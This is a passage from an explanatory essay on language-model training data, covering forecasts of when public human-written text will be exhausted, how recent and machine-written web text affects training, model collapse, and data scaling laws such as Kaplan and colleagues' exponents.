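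D = √(20C / 6)

A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would use about 400 trillion tokens. This is roughly the effective stock of human-written text projected for 2028, allowing for some growth.

The forecast, which gives the two projections equal weight, is that a single training run will use the full stock of text in 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. The date doesn't depend very strongly on the size of the stock. The 90% interval for the stock covers a factor of ten, but training sets that grow 2.4-fold a year grow tenfold in 2.6 years.

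Overtraining brings forward the date by which developers would use all the available text. If they train on five times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter, they need √5 (about 2.2) times as much data for the same compute. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that developers would then use all the text by 2027, and that 100-fold overtraining would have moved the date to 2025. Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, its 2024 model, by a factor of about ten.

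### The forecast in December 2026

Some developers publish the size of their training sets, which allows a partial test of the forecast. The figures in the table come from Epoch AI's list of training sets, Tramel's *Synthetic pretraining tracker* and, for DeepSeek's model, Trilogy AI's *The Gap Closes Again*.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Meta | July 2023 | 2 |
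| Llama 3 | Meta | April 2024 | 15 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | April 2025 | 30 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 15.5 |
| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu AI | July 2025 | 23 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 |

Moonshot later trained Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images to make Kimi K2.5, according to Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*. Epoch AI also lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but this looks like an estimate from training compute rather than a number OpenAI released.

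From Llama 3 to Qwen3, the largest set in the table grew by a factor of 2.4 in one year, exactly on trend. Qwen3's is still the largest disclosed set, although at that pace the largest would have passed 100 trillion tokens around June 2026 and would now be about 150 trillion. This may be because good text has become hard to find or because developers have moved compute to other kinds of training. The disclosed sets may also be a poor guide to the biggest ones, because the leading American labs keep theirs secret.

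Epoch AI's newer work hasn't changed the estimate of the stock much. Its *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, gives a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens and says that developers could plausibly exhaust general-purpose public text before 2027. It estimates that training sets grow 2.7-fold a year, though it expects growth in human-written data to slow. It also forecasts that data as a whole will last until 2030, because developers can turn to images, video and synthetic data. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, still cites the older range of 2026 to 2032 for when public text will run out, according to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*.

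Others think the text has already run out. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2024 that the world had reached "peak data", and Elon Musk later said much the same. In September 2026, Yang Hongxia, an AI professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, told a forum in Guangzhou that scaling laws still hold, but people talk about them less because openly crawlable web data is gone (reported by the Chinese business outlet 凤凰网财经 in *杨红霞：为什么“AI大力出奇迹”失效？*, 2026). Yang proposes merging thousands of specialized models, each with good local data, and she founded a company in this area.

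OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* rejects the claim that data has run out, noting that almost all of the models in question learned from the public web. OpenMined builds tools for using private data without exposing it, so it has an interest in the question too. In 2024, Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, doubted that a shortage would matter so much, since developers could also train more specialized models. He said that "we don't necessarily need to train larger and larger models" (O'Brien, 2024, *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data*).

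Much of this disagreement comes down to how strictly developers filter. If they can use 40% of the indexed web, there are about 200 trillion tokens of distinct text, and Qwen3's 36 trillion would be less than a fifth of it. If only the best 10% is worth using, there are 51 trillion, and Qwen3's set would be 70% as large. For a developer that relies on Common Crawl alone, the same percentages give just 13 to 52 trillion tokens. Yang's claim could therefore be true for a developer that uses only Common Crawl and filters it strictly, while a developer with its own crawler and looser standards still has a lot left. (Qwen3's tokens needn't all be distinct web text, so these comparisons are rough.)

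### Blocked crawlers and paid text

Website owners can ask AI companies' crawlers to stay away, or block them. *The Data Wall*, a web page last updated in June 2026, reports that the Data Provenance Initiative, a group that audits training data, has documented a sharp drop in the content open to crawlers. The page also cites figures from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. The growth of AI crawling slowed from 32% in April 2025 to 4% in July as more publishers blocked it. Publishers have a clear motive, since Anthropic's crawlers fetched about 38,000 pages for every visitor the company sent back.

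Blocking AI crawlers limits access to new text more than to old text. A developer that crawled a site in 2022 still has those pages, and O'Brien notes that site owners often closed off their data only after AI companies had taken it. Wikipedia, by contrast, places few restrictions on how AI companies use its articles.

OpenAI and Google have also signed licensing deals worth millions of dollars for access to text from platforms and publishers, according to Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast*. The companies gain permission and quality from these deals more than volume. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that all the posts and comments on Reddit, which has such deals, come to about 0.6 trillion tokens, or 0.2% of the effective stock.

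Old books are another source. Toohey reports in *AI companies are buying up old books* (2026) that the company ISBNdb offers AI labs printed books from before 2022, in lots of 1,000 to 1 million. The books that Villalobos and colleagues used to test tokenizers averaged 587,000 characters, or about 140,000 tokens. A million books of that length would contain 0.14 trillion tokens, less than 0.5% of Qwen3's training set.

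Hiring people to write enough new text would be very expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages and produce 70 trillion words a year. That is about 90 trillion tokens, close to all the distinct usable text on the indexed web. Depue argues in *A Stargate for Data* that AI labs are heading toward spending more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030.

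### Private messages, speech and video

People write far more in private than in public. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Meta's messaging apps alone carried 165 trillion tokens a year around 2020. They based this on 100 billion messages a day, with an average length of 5.66 words, which they converted to 4.5 tokens. At their own rate of 0.8 words per token, an average message contains about 7 tokens, which raises the total to roughly 260 trillion.

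Private text could bring the raw stock to about 3,000 trillion tokens, but they calculate that this would delay full use of the stock by only a year and a half. They also doubt that developers could use most of this private text, because training on private messages would gravely violate their writers' privacy, rival companies hold different parts of the data, and the quality is probably low.

Speech is easier to get, because a transcription program can turn public videos into text. People upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or nearly a trillion seconds a year. People speak 100 to 160 words a minute, which is about 2 to 3 tokens a second. Even if someone were talking in every second of every video, ten years of uploads at this rate would contain only 20 to 30 trillion tokens, about as many as one large training set.

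The images themselves could add more, depending on how many text tokens each is worth. Villalobos and colleagues chose 30 as a compromise between estimates ranging from three to several hundred, and concluded that images and video wouldn't prevent a shortage. Epoch AI later became more optimistic, suggesting in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* that images, audio and video could triple the available data, and in *AI in 2030* that they could multiply it by ten or more. It is still uncertain whether a model learns as much from them as from text.

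Scientific instruments produce even more data. Astronomy and genomics together generate several million terabytes a year, or about 10¹⁸ tokens by a simple conversion from bytes. This is a thousand times the estimates for text and video, but the data is noisy and highly repetitive, and it isn't clear that a language model would learn much from it.

### Languages other than English

The supply of text also varies widely between languages. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English, according to Villalobos and colleagues, but another organization puts the English share of web content at 20%. If the lower figure is right, their sources overrepresent English and the web could hold 2.25 times as much text as they estimated. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, the extra text would last less than a year.

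Chinese has over a billion speakers but makes up 1.3% of web content, as Stan reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026). English makes up 49%, Spanish 6% and Japanese 5%. If the Chinese share is the same when measured in tokens, the indexed web has about 6.6 trillion tokens of Chinese text, of which perhaps 1.3 trillion are good enough for training. In that case, most of DeepSeek's 33 trillion training tokens must have come from other languages, code or sources outside the indexed web.

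Much Chinese writing is on platforms such as WeChat and Douyin, which don't share their data with outside developers. Chinese publishers have begun to forbid AI training on their work. In June 2026, China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated training datasets by 2028 for fields including manufacturing, healthcare, finance and autonomous driving.

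## Whether recent data is worth more than old data

Perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the web's text is less than two years old. That share could still explain much of the progress of neural networks if models learned far more from new text than from old. Text can lose value with age because the world changes, so that an old page may name a former prime minister as the current one. Language changes too, as when people began to write "COVID-19". But since late 2022 language models have written a good deal of new text, which may make new text worth less than old.

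### How quickly text loses value

In *Time and the Value of Data* (2022), Valavi, Hestness and colleagues expressed the effect of data's age as an equivalent reduction in the amount of data. They divided Reddit posts and comments from 2006 to 2018 by date, mostly into single months, and trained language models with 45 million parameters on 1.25 million to 40 million words from one period at a time. For each period, they fitted a curve relating the model's loss to the amount of training text. They then tested each model on text from all the other periods.

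Suppose a model trained on 100 megabytes of text from 2010 has a loss of 4.5 on text from 2017. If the curve for 2017 shows that 50 megabytes of text from 2017 would give the same loss, the old text is half as effective as the new text. *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (2022), a companion paper, defines "effectiveness" as the ratio of these two amounts. Valavi and colleagues found that Reddit text lost half its value in seven to eight years, and the decline looked much the same whichever year the training text came from.

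Text that loses half its value in seven years loses 9.4% a year, if the rate is steady. In the formula for the recent share, this has the same effect as deleting 9.4% of the old text every year. If the amount of text grows by 5% a year, the last two years' share of the total value is

1 − (0.906 / 1.05)² = 0.26

So text from the last two years would make up 9% of the web's text by volume and 26% by value. Text would have to lose two thirds of its value every year for the share by value to reach 90%.

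This is a rough calculation, because the 50% figure applies only to training sets of 100 megabytes. Valavi and colleagues proved that even an unlimited amount of old text can be worth only a limited amount of current text, since a model that has learned the language of 2010 perfectly still hasn't learned that of 2017. Age therefore reduces the value of text more as training sets grow, and today's are over a million times larger than 100 megabytes. On the other hand, Reddit threads probably date faster than most writing, and developers train on text from many years together rather than text from a single year.

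### What goes out of date

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, trained pairs of models with 287 million parameters on equal amounts of text and tested them on documents from 2018 and 2019. In each pair, one model's training text ended in September 2017, and the other's included documents from the test years that weren't in the test set. On a large collection of news, the out-of-date model's loss was 0.15 higher per word, which is equivalent to choosing among 16% more equally likely words. The difference was 0.06 on a smaller news collection and 0.08 on abstracts of scientific papers. It was larger for test documents written longer after the out-of-date model's training text ended.

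The out-of-date model's predictions worsened fastest on proper nouns and numbers, and faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle. It did worst on words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok", a nerve agent in the news in 2018. On these words it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 110 equally likely words, compared with 22 for words in general.

Sometimes the task changes more than the language does. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021), Luu, Khashabi and colleagues trained GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to predict whether a tweet was written by a Republican or a Democratic US politician. On tweets from 2020, a version tuned on labeled tweets from 2015 scored 48 out of 100, while one tuned on tweets from 2020 scored 78. Further pretraining on unlabeled tweets from 2020 raised the older version's score only to 51.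 One reason is that Republicans wrote about two thirds of the tweets in 2015, while Democrats wrote about two thirds in 2020. By contrast, scores for predicting the star rating of a restaurant review fell by only about 1 point over five years.

Models trained on recent text are at a disadvantage with old documents, so recent data isn't better for everything. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the same web dataset from Common Crawl snapshots of different years and pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on each version. The models did worse on test data from before or after their training text was collected, and further training on the test task didn't remove the penalty. Newer web text was also more diverse and less toxic, but an automatic classifier rated it lower in quality.

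GPT-3, which is already six years old, is over a hundred times larger than the largest model in these experiments. But there is no sign that larger models avoid the problem. When Lazaridou and colleagues made their model 60% larger, its predictions improved overall but went out of date just as fast, and by late 2019 the smaller model trained on newer data was ahead. Longpre and colleagues found a bigger penalty in models with 1.5 billion parameters than in models with 20 million.

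### Eleven years of web crawls

The most thorough recent test is *TiC-LM*, by Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025). They sorted Common Crawl's snapshots from May 2013 to July 2024 into 114 dated sets, then trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the sets in date order. Each model trained first on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then on a fixed number of tokens at each later step, with or without older text mixed in.

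Models trained only on each new month's text gradually forgot earlier months. When half of each month's training text came from earlier months, the 3-billion-parameter model did about as well on web text as a series of models retrained from scratch every two years, while using 2.6 times less compute. When the models trained only on new text, their penalty on text from months they hadn't reached yet was nearly the same for both sizes, at 0.154 for the smaller model and 0.161 for the larger.

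The best amount of old text to include depended on the subject. The table gives the loss of the 3-billion-parameter models on text from about the same date as their newest training data, minus the loss of a model trained once on all the months. Lower numbers are better.

| Test text | New month only | Half new, half old | All months equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch documentation | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 |
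| Stack Overflow answers | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Mathematics answers | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 |

PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, came out in 2016, so earlier crawls are of little use for learning about it. NumPy, a library for numerical work, dates back to 1995, and old crawls contain a lot about it. For mathematics, where old proofs remain valid, the crawls from before February 2016 were the most useful.

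The age of the data made very little difference to general ability. Li and colleagues averaged scores on 22 standard tests of knowledge and language understanding. The model trained only on text from May 2013 scored 48.5%, while a model trained on twice as many tokens, drawn from all eleven years, scored 50.6%. Some of that two-point gain must come from the extra training, so the newer text can't have added much.

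### Knowledge cutoffs

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data ends. The model can't have learned about later events in training, but someone can supply that information afterward. Developers often publish a cutoff, but a model may have learned little about the months just before it, so its effective cutoff can be earlier.

One cause is that a new crawl contains mostly old pages. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl's July 2026 snapshot for the Pew Research Center. An AI detector found significant signs of AI writing in 10% of all the pages and in 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If the dated pages are typical, and nearly all the AI writing is on pages from after the release, then only about 10/35, or 29%, of the snapshot is newer than ChatGPT.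 If pages also turn over at a steady rate, about 17% of the snapshot is less than two years old. These estimates are rough because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, according to the study's methodology.

Another cause is that people continue to write about events for years. Suppose a minister serves for eight years and leaves office a month before the cutoff. If people write about the office at a constant rate, the training data contains 96 months of pages with the old name and one month with the new one. Li and colleagues found that models often predicted the facts in a given month's Wikipedia best after training on crawls from years later. They also cite 2024 work by Cheng and colleagues on how outdated text gets into newer crawls.

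A search tool makes a stale model much less of a problem, because it finds a current page and adds the text to the model's input. The model can then copy a new name without having learned it in training. Experiments by Lazaridou and colleagues, which predate chatbots with search, suggest why this works. When a recently popular word appeared in a document for the first time, their out-of-date model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 695 equally likely words. When the word had already appeared in the text it was given, that number fell to 76. The researchers also gave two models news articles from 2009 and asked questions about them. A model whose training data ended in 2008 did exactly as well as one whose data ran through 2009.

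With search, a developer doesn't have to retrain a model just to tell it who won an election. But search doesn't help if the model fails to look something up or if the pages it finds are wrong.

### How much of the new text is machine-written

The best recent measurements of AI writing on the web differ by a factor of five, partly because they count different things.

| Source | What it counts | Date | AI share |
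|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English-language pages in a crawl | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English-language pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages | August 2026 | 33% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published websites | mid-2025 | 35% |
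| Graphite | New English-language articles, mostly AI-written | early 2026 | 50% |

The largest of these studies, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), covered 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. It counted pages that AI had written or edited, and left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also included AI-assisted writing. In *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the marketing firm Graphite counted an article only if most of its text appeared to be AI-generated. Any such line is blurry because many people now use AI to outline, draft or rewrite their own articles, as Axios pointed out in *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

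Detectors make two kinds of mistakes: they flag some human writing, and they miss some AI writing. If both error rates are known, the true share is

(share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Bestvater and colleagues' detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, almost all of them presumably human-written. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the same detector catches about 72.5% of fully AI-generated English text. Correcting for both rates gives a share for July 2026 of (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.725 − 0.01), or about 13%.

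That is still far below the 33% that Visokay and colleagues found for English-only pages, using the same detector and archive for nearly the same month. Their settings seem to have been less strict, since they flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, and the two groups may have extracted different parts of each page. Given this disagreement, Visokay and colleagues' 95% interval for their overall figure, 22.9% to 24.4%, looks much too narrow. Their detector also caught only 36% of AI text in other languages. They used a second detector for English, but by their own analysis it did little better than chance on web pages.

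Graphite reports error rates below 2% on average, but it tested for missed AI writing only on articles it had generated itself, with no human editing. It also found that the AI share of new articles has been flat since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of all pages has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 in the two years before. A flat AI share of new articles could keep raising the AI share of all pages, but it wouldn't make that share rise faster. Pages other than English-language articles may explain the difference.

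AI writing is least common on the sites that other sites link to most. Visokay and colleagues estimate its share at 12% for the most central group of sites and 27.5% for the least central, which includes small businesses and personal pages. The share is 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on .gov and .edu sites. A developer who favors well-known sources would therefore collect less AI text than these averages suggest.

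### Model collapse

The worry about machine-written text is that models will learn from other models' output until they lose touch with human writing. Shumailov and colleagues described this process, model collapse, in 2024. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains it as a gradual loss of rare material:

1. A model trains on human text and learns roughly how often different words and ideas occur.
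2. It writes a limited amount of text, and by chance some of the rare ones don't appear.
3. A second model trains only on that text and learns that the missing ones hardly ever occur.
4. The second model writes the training text for a third, which loses more, and nothing brings back what has gone.

A text of a million tokens might contain many phrases that appear only once. If a model learned all the frequencies perfectly and then wrote a million tokens, each of these phrases would have a 37% chance of not appearing. If each new model learned from the previous model's text in the same way, 84% of the phrases would be gone after ten generations. The remaining phrases would appear about six times each on average, so the text would become more repetitive as well as less varied.

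Model collapse requires each model generation's output to replace the earlier training data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in 2024 that collapse is largely avoidable if developers add new data to the old. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites several supporting studies, but describes collapse as inevitable for models trained only on synthetic data.

A simpler problem shows how much difference it makes. Suppose that each model has to estimate an average from 1,000 numbers, and then generates 1,000 new numbers around its estimate. If the new numbers replace the old ones, the random errors add up, and after 100 generations the expected squared error is 100 times what it was at the start. If every model uses all the numbers so far, the newest batch in generation k is only 1/k of the data and adds only 1/k² as much squared error. The total is

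1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

times the original error, which never exceeds 1.65 however many generations there are. This holds even though no real data arrives after the first batch.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a more general statistical model. If synthetic data completely replaces real data, larger samples only delay the collapse, and delaying it for twice as many generations takes four times as much data. Keeping even 1% real data changes this result.

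Even when a model avoids collapse, machine-written text may be less useful than human text. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that, in some settings, as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *ForTIFAI* (2025) sets up a test, inspired by Gerstgrasser and colleagues' work, in which human text falls from 100% to 15% of the data over six stages because synthetic text accumulates faster. Developers who keep every old page can still end up with mostly machine-written data.

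Large-scale experiments are more encouraging than the 0.1% result, at least for a single generation. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that web text rephrased by a model didn't necessarily make new models worse, and could help substantially when mixed with natural text in the right proportion. Synthetic textbooks often made them worse, even when most of the training data was natural. But researchers generated both kinds of text deliberately, and marketing pages from the open web could be less useful than either.

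New web pages add to old ones more than they replace them, and Common Crawl's older snapshots still give developers a large supply of text from before ChatGPT. They have no such supply of text about anything that has happened since, because pages about those events date from the same years as the AI writing.

### When a larger recent share helps

If training compute and model size are fixed, each token of recent text replaces a token of older text. This is worthwhile for news, new software and anything else that has changed since the older text appeared, but only if the model has to answer from memory, because a search tool removes much of the advantage.

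Replacing old data with new data can make a model worse in slow-moving subjects. Li and colleagues' models got worse at mathematics and NumPy when they were trained only on new web crawls. Replacing human text with unfiltered machine-written text could do more damage, although nobody has measured how much such text has already harmed the largest models.

The age of the text hardly seems to matter for general language ability. Eleven years of newer text and twice as much training raised the average test score by two points, so old text can still supply most of what a model learns in pretraining. A developer with too little data gains from more text of almost any age, and the gain depends on how fast the loss falls as the training set grows.

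## How error falls as training data grows

Researchers measure how much extra training data helps by training the same kind of model on larger and larger samples and testing each version on the same held-out data. A plot of error against the amount of training data is called a learning curve. Some of the best-known learning curves are older than today's language models.

### From confusable words to 300 million images

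In 2001, most researchers in language processing still compared their methods on training sets of a million words or less. Banko and Brill (2001) used up to a billion words in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*. They worked at Microsoft and wanted a better grammar checker, so they studied how to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Nobody has to label training examples by hand for this task, because the writer of a well-edited text has already chosen the right word. They trained four simple learning methods on increasing amounts of news, literature, scientific abstracts and government transcripts, then tested them on *Wall Street Journal* text kept out of the training set.

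Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in training data, and was still rising at a billion words. The error rate in choosing between "then" and "than" fell from 3.8% with a million words to 1.2% with a billion. For "among" and "between", which are harder to tell apart, it fell from 18.2% to 9.8%. Letting several methods vote on the answer improved results when the training set was small but made them worse when it was very large.

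Google went further, processing a trillion words from public web pages and publishing counts of every five-word sequence that appeared at least 40 times (Google Research, *All Our N-gram are Belong to You*). Three of its researchers, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, drew on this experience in a 2009 article, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They argued, mainly from speech recognition and translation, that "simple models and a lot of data trump more elaborate models" trained on less data. In a blog post of the same name, Pereira (2009) urged researchers to stop acting as if their goal were "extremely elegant theories".

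The article also suggested, in a passage quoted by *Semantic interpretation and the effectiveness of big data* (2009), that for many tasks a billion or so examples cover nearly all the distinctions people care about. In 2020, loss on next-token prediction was still falling steadily at 23 billion tokens, so it is not one of those tasks.

The preference for simple models is also outdated, as an experiment with images shows. The largest standard training set for image recognition, ImageNet, had stayed at about a million labeled pictures since 2011. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) used 300 million pictures that Google had labeled automatically. About a fifth of the labels were wrong. They trained networks on random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million pictures and on the full set, then adapted each network to other tasks,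 such as locating objects in a scene.

Scores rose by about the same number of points each time the training set roughly tripled. On a standard object-detection test, a network scored 34.3 after training on ImageNet and 36.7 after training on the 300 million pictures. That is 2.4 points for 250 times as many pictures, or 0.3 points per doubling. Larger networks gained more from the extra data, with an increase of 3 points for a network with 152 layers but only 1.9 for one with 50. The gains might have been larger with a full training run of ten passes through the data, but two months on 50 processors was enough for only four.

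Sun and colleagues described the relation as logarithmic, so each tripling of the training data adds the same number of points to the score. This can't continue forever, because the score has a maximum. But over a 30-fold range, a logarithm and a power law with a small exponent look very similar.

### Learning curves in four fields

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu measured learning curves for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained models on samples that doubled in size at each step, until the largest was 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest, and looked for the best model size for each sample. This took about 50 years of processor time. Error followed a power law in all four fields, but the exponents differed greatly. The last two columns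 of the table are calculated from the exponents.

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Effect of doubling the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language modeling, by word | Loss | 0.0656 | −4% | 39,000× |
| Language modeling, by character | Loss | 0.0936 | −6% | 1,600× |
| German–English translation | Tokens wrong | 0.128 | −8% | 220× |
| Speech recognition | Characters wrong | 0.299 | −19% | 10× |
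| Image classification | Images wrong | 0.309 | −19% | 9× |

*Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), a follow-up by Hestness and two colleagues, projected how much data each field would need to reach a target accuracy. Language needed the most, because language models are the hardest to improve with data alone. Comparisons between fields are rough, since the exponents depend on how error is measured. When Hestness and colleagues counted an image as correct if the right label was among the network's top five guesses, the exponent for the same networks rose from 0.309 to 0.488.

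Changing the network's design moved the learning curve up or down but barely changed its slope. Two very different designs for word-level models had exponents within about 1% of each other. A better design therefore reduces error by a similar percentage at every training set size, but has little effect on how much doubling the data helps.

Hestness and colleagues divided the learning curve into three regions. In the first, a model has so little data that it does no better than guessing. Their image classifiers, which had 1,000 categories, stayed at chance until they had about 25 pictures per category. In the second, the power-law region, each new example reduces error by less than the one before. In the third, the curve flattens as it approaches the irreducible error, which comes from mislabeled examples and from inputs that don't contain enough information to determine the answer. They reached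 this last region only on toy problems.

A regular curve is most useful if researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) tested this on six image datasets and three text datasets, varying the size of the model and the training set together. They fitted a power law that levels off at an irreducible error. Using models with up to a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, they predicted the error of the full-size models on ImageNet and a set of Wikipedia articles to within about 5%.

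### Three laws for language models

The laws that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 each describe what happens when only one input is scarce:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)⁰·⁰⁷⁶

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)⁰·⁰⁹⁵

L(C) = (2.7 × 10²⁸ / C)⁰·⁰⁵⁰

The law for parameters applies to models trained on more than enough text until their loss stops improving. N excludes the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into the numbers the network works with, because including them made the trend much less clear.

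The law for data applies to a large model trained on a limited amount of text. Such a model eventually starts to memorize its training text, so training has to stop when the loss on held-out text stops falling. Kaplan and colleagues measured this law by training a network of about 700 million parameters on samples of 22 million to 23 billion tokens.

The law for compute applies when text is plentiful, the model is the best size for the available compute, and batches are small. A batch is the text a model processes between updates to its parameters. The constant is in FLOP, converted from the paper's unit.

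| Scarce input | Exponent | Effect of 2× | Effect of 10× | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | −5% | −16% | 9,100× |
| Data | 0.095 | −6% | −20% | 1,500× |
| Compute | 0.050 | −3% | −11% | 1,000,000× |

These percentages apply only while the other inputs are plentiful. Doubling the data does little for a model that is too small to use it, and a formula that covers both data and model size has to account for this.

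### What more data buys

For data, the figures in the table come from

2⁻⁰·⁰⁹⁵ = 0.94

10⁻⁰·⁰⁹⁵ = 0.80

2^(1/0.095) ≈ 1,500

The data law predicts the following losses for four training sets, the last of which is larger than any Kaplan and colleagues used.

| Training tokens | Predicted loss | Fall in loss per billion tokens added |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 3.50 | |
| 1 billion | 2.82 | 0.76 |
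| 10 billion | 2.26 | 0.061 |
| 100 billion | 1.82 | 0.0049 |

Each tenfold increase in training data cuts the loss by the same 20%, so a developer can estimate the benefit of a larger training set before paying for it. After each increase, though, an extra billion tokens lowers the loss by only about a twelfth as much as before.

At the scale of today's training sets, further reductions in loss require enormous amounts of data. Kaplan and colleagues had about 22 billion tokens for training, for which the formula gives a loss of 2.10. Halving that loss would take about 32 trillion tokens, close to the largest training sets that developers have disclosed. Halving it again would take 48,000 trillion, or 160 times the effective stock of human-written text. The formula would become inaccurate long before that point because it leaves out the irreducible loss.

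### Better data moves the curve

Kaplan and colleagues trained their models on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. When they tested the models on books, Wikipedia and unfiltered web pages, the loss was higher than on text like the training data, but the two fell in parallel as the models grew. The constants in their laws are specific to the collection of text and the tokenizer they used, but the improvement carries over to other text.

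If better data lowers the loss by the same percentage at every size, it moves the whole curve down. When the exponent is small, even a slight shift is worth a lot of extra data. Suppose that filtering lowers a language model's loss by 5%. To get the same reduction from more unfiltered text, a developer would need

(1 / 0.95)^(1/0.095) ≈ 1.7

times as much. With the exponent for speech recognition, 1.2 times as much would be enough. A better training method can have the same effect. Hestness and colleagues lowered the loss of their character-level models by about 5% by switching to a different method of adjusting the parameters, which was worth about 70% more data.

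Filtering also leaves less data to train on. A filter that keeps a fifth of the text helps a developer who is short of text only if each remaining token is worth more than five unfiltered ones. A developer with more text than their compute can process loses nothing by discarding the worst text. This may be why some of the best results with Common Crawl came from models trained on only a tenth of it.

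A better collection of pictures can improve a model even when the number of examples is the same. Google later built a set of nearly 3 billion pictures to succeed the set of 300 million. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that a model trained on the new set was already ahead of one trained on the old set before either had processed 300 million pictures. At that point, both had seen the same number of pictures, with no repeats, so the advantage must have come from the choice of pictures or their labels.

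Wrong labels don't always do much harm. Sun and colleagues' scores kept rising as they added data, even though a fifth of their labels were wrong. Banko and Brill had less success with automatic labels. They used ten classifiers trained on a million words to label more text, and kept only the cases where all ten agreed. Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2% with 100 million words of this text, then fell to 95.9% with 500 million. Using every automatic label lowered it to 76%, while a billion words with correct labels gave 98.8%.

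It is less clear whether better data can make the curve steeper as well as lower. Hestness and colleagues found nothing that changed the exponent, which sets the steepness, and suggested data filtering as one thing to try next.

### How reliable the exponents are

Kaplan and colleagues found trends spanning eight orders of magnitude (powers of ten) in compute and six in parameters, but only a little over two in data. Their formula fitted poorly for the smallest sample, which was so small that one pass through it took just 40 parameter updates. The largest disclosed training set today has 36 trillion tokens, about 1,600 times as many as theirs. Developers have therefore gone more than three orders of magnitude beyond a measured range that spans just over two.

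A small change in the exponent also makes a large difference to how much data is needed. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent for data of 0.095 when they fitted parameters and data separately, and 0.103 when they fitted them together. Halving the loss takes about 1,500 times as much data with the first value and about 840 times as much with the second.

Leaving out the irreducible loss can cause a larger error. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) shows that this can make an exponent look less than half its true size. For example, if the irreducible loss is 1.5, and the rest of the loss starts at 1.5 and falls with an exponent of 0.2, then a power law fitted to the total loss without an irreducible term will have an exponent below 0.1.

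| Data | Total loss | Apparent exponent since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.00 | |
| 10× | 2.45 | 0.089 |
| 100× | 2.10 | 0.067 |
| 1,000× | 1.88 | 0.048 |

A straight line through these four points on logarithmic axes gives an exponent of 0.068, about a third of the true one. The points bend away from the line, but noisy measurements would make the bend easy to miss. *Scaling Laws For Deep Learning Based Image Reconstruction* (2022) describes the same effect in a simplified problem where the irreducible error can be calculated. The true exponent applies only to the part of the loss above the irreducible loss, so its larger value doesn't mean that more data lowers the total loss faster than the measurements show.

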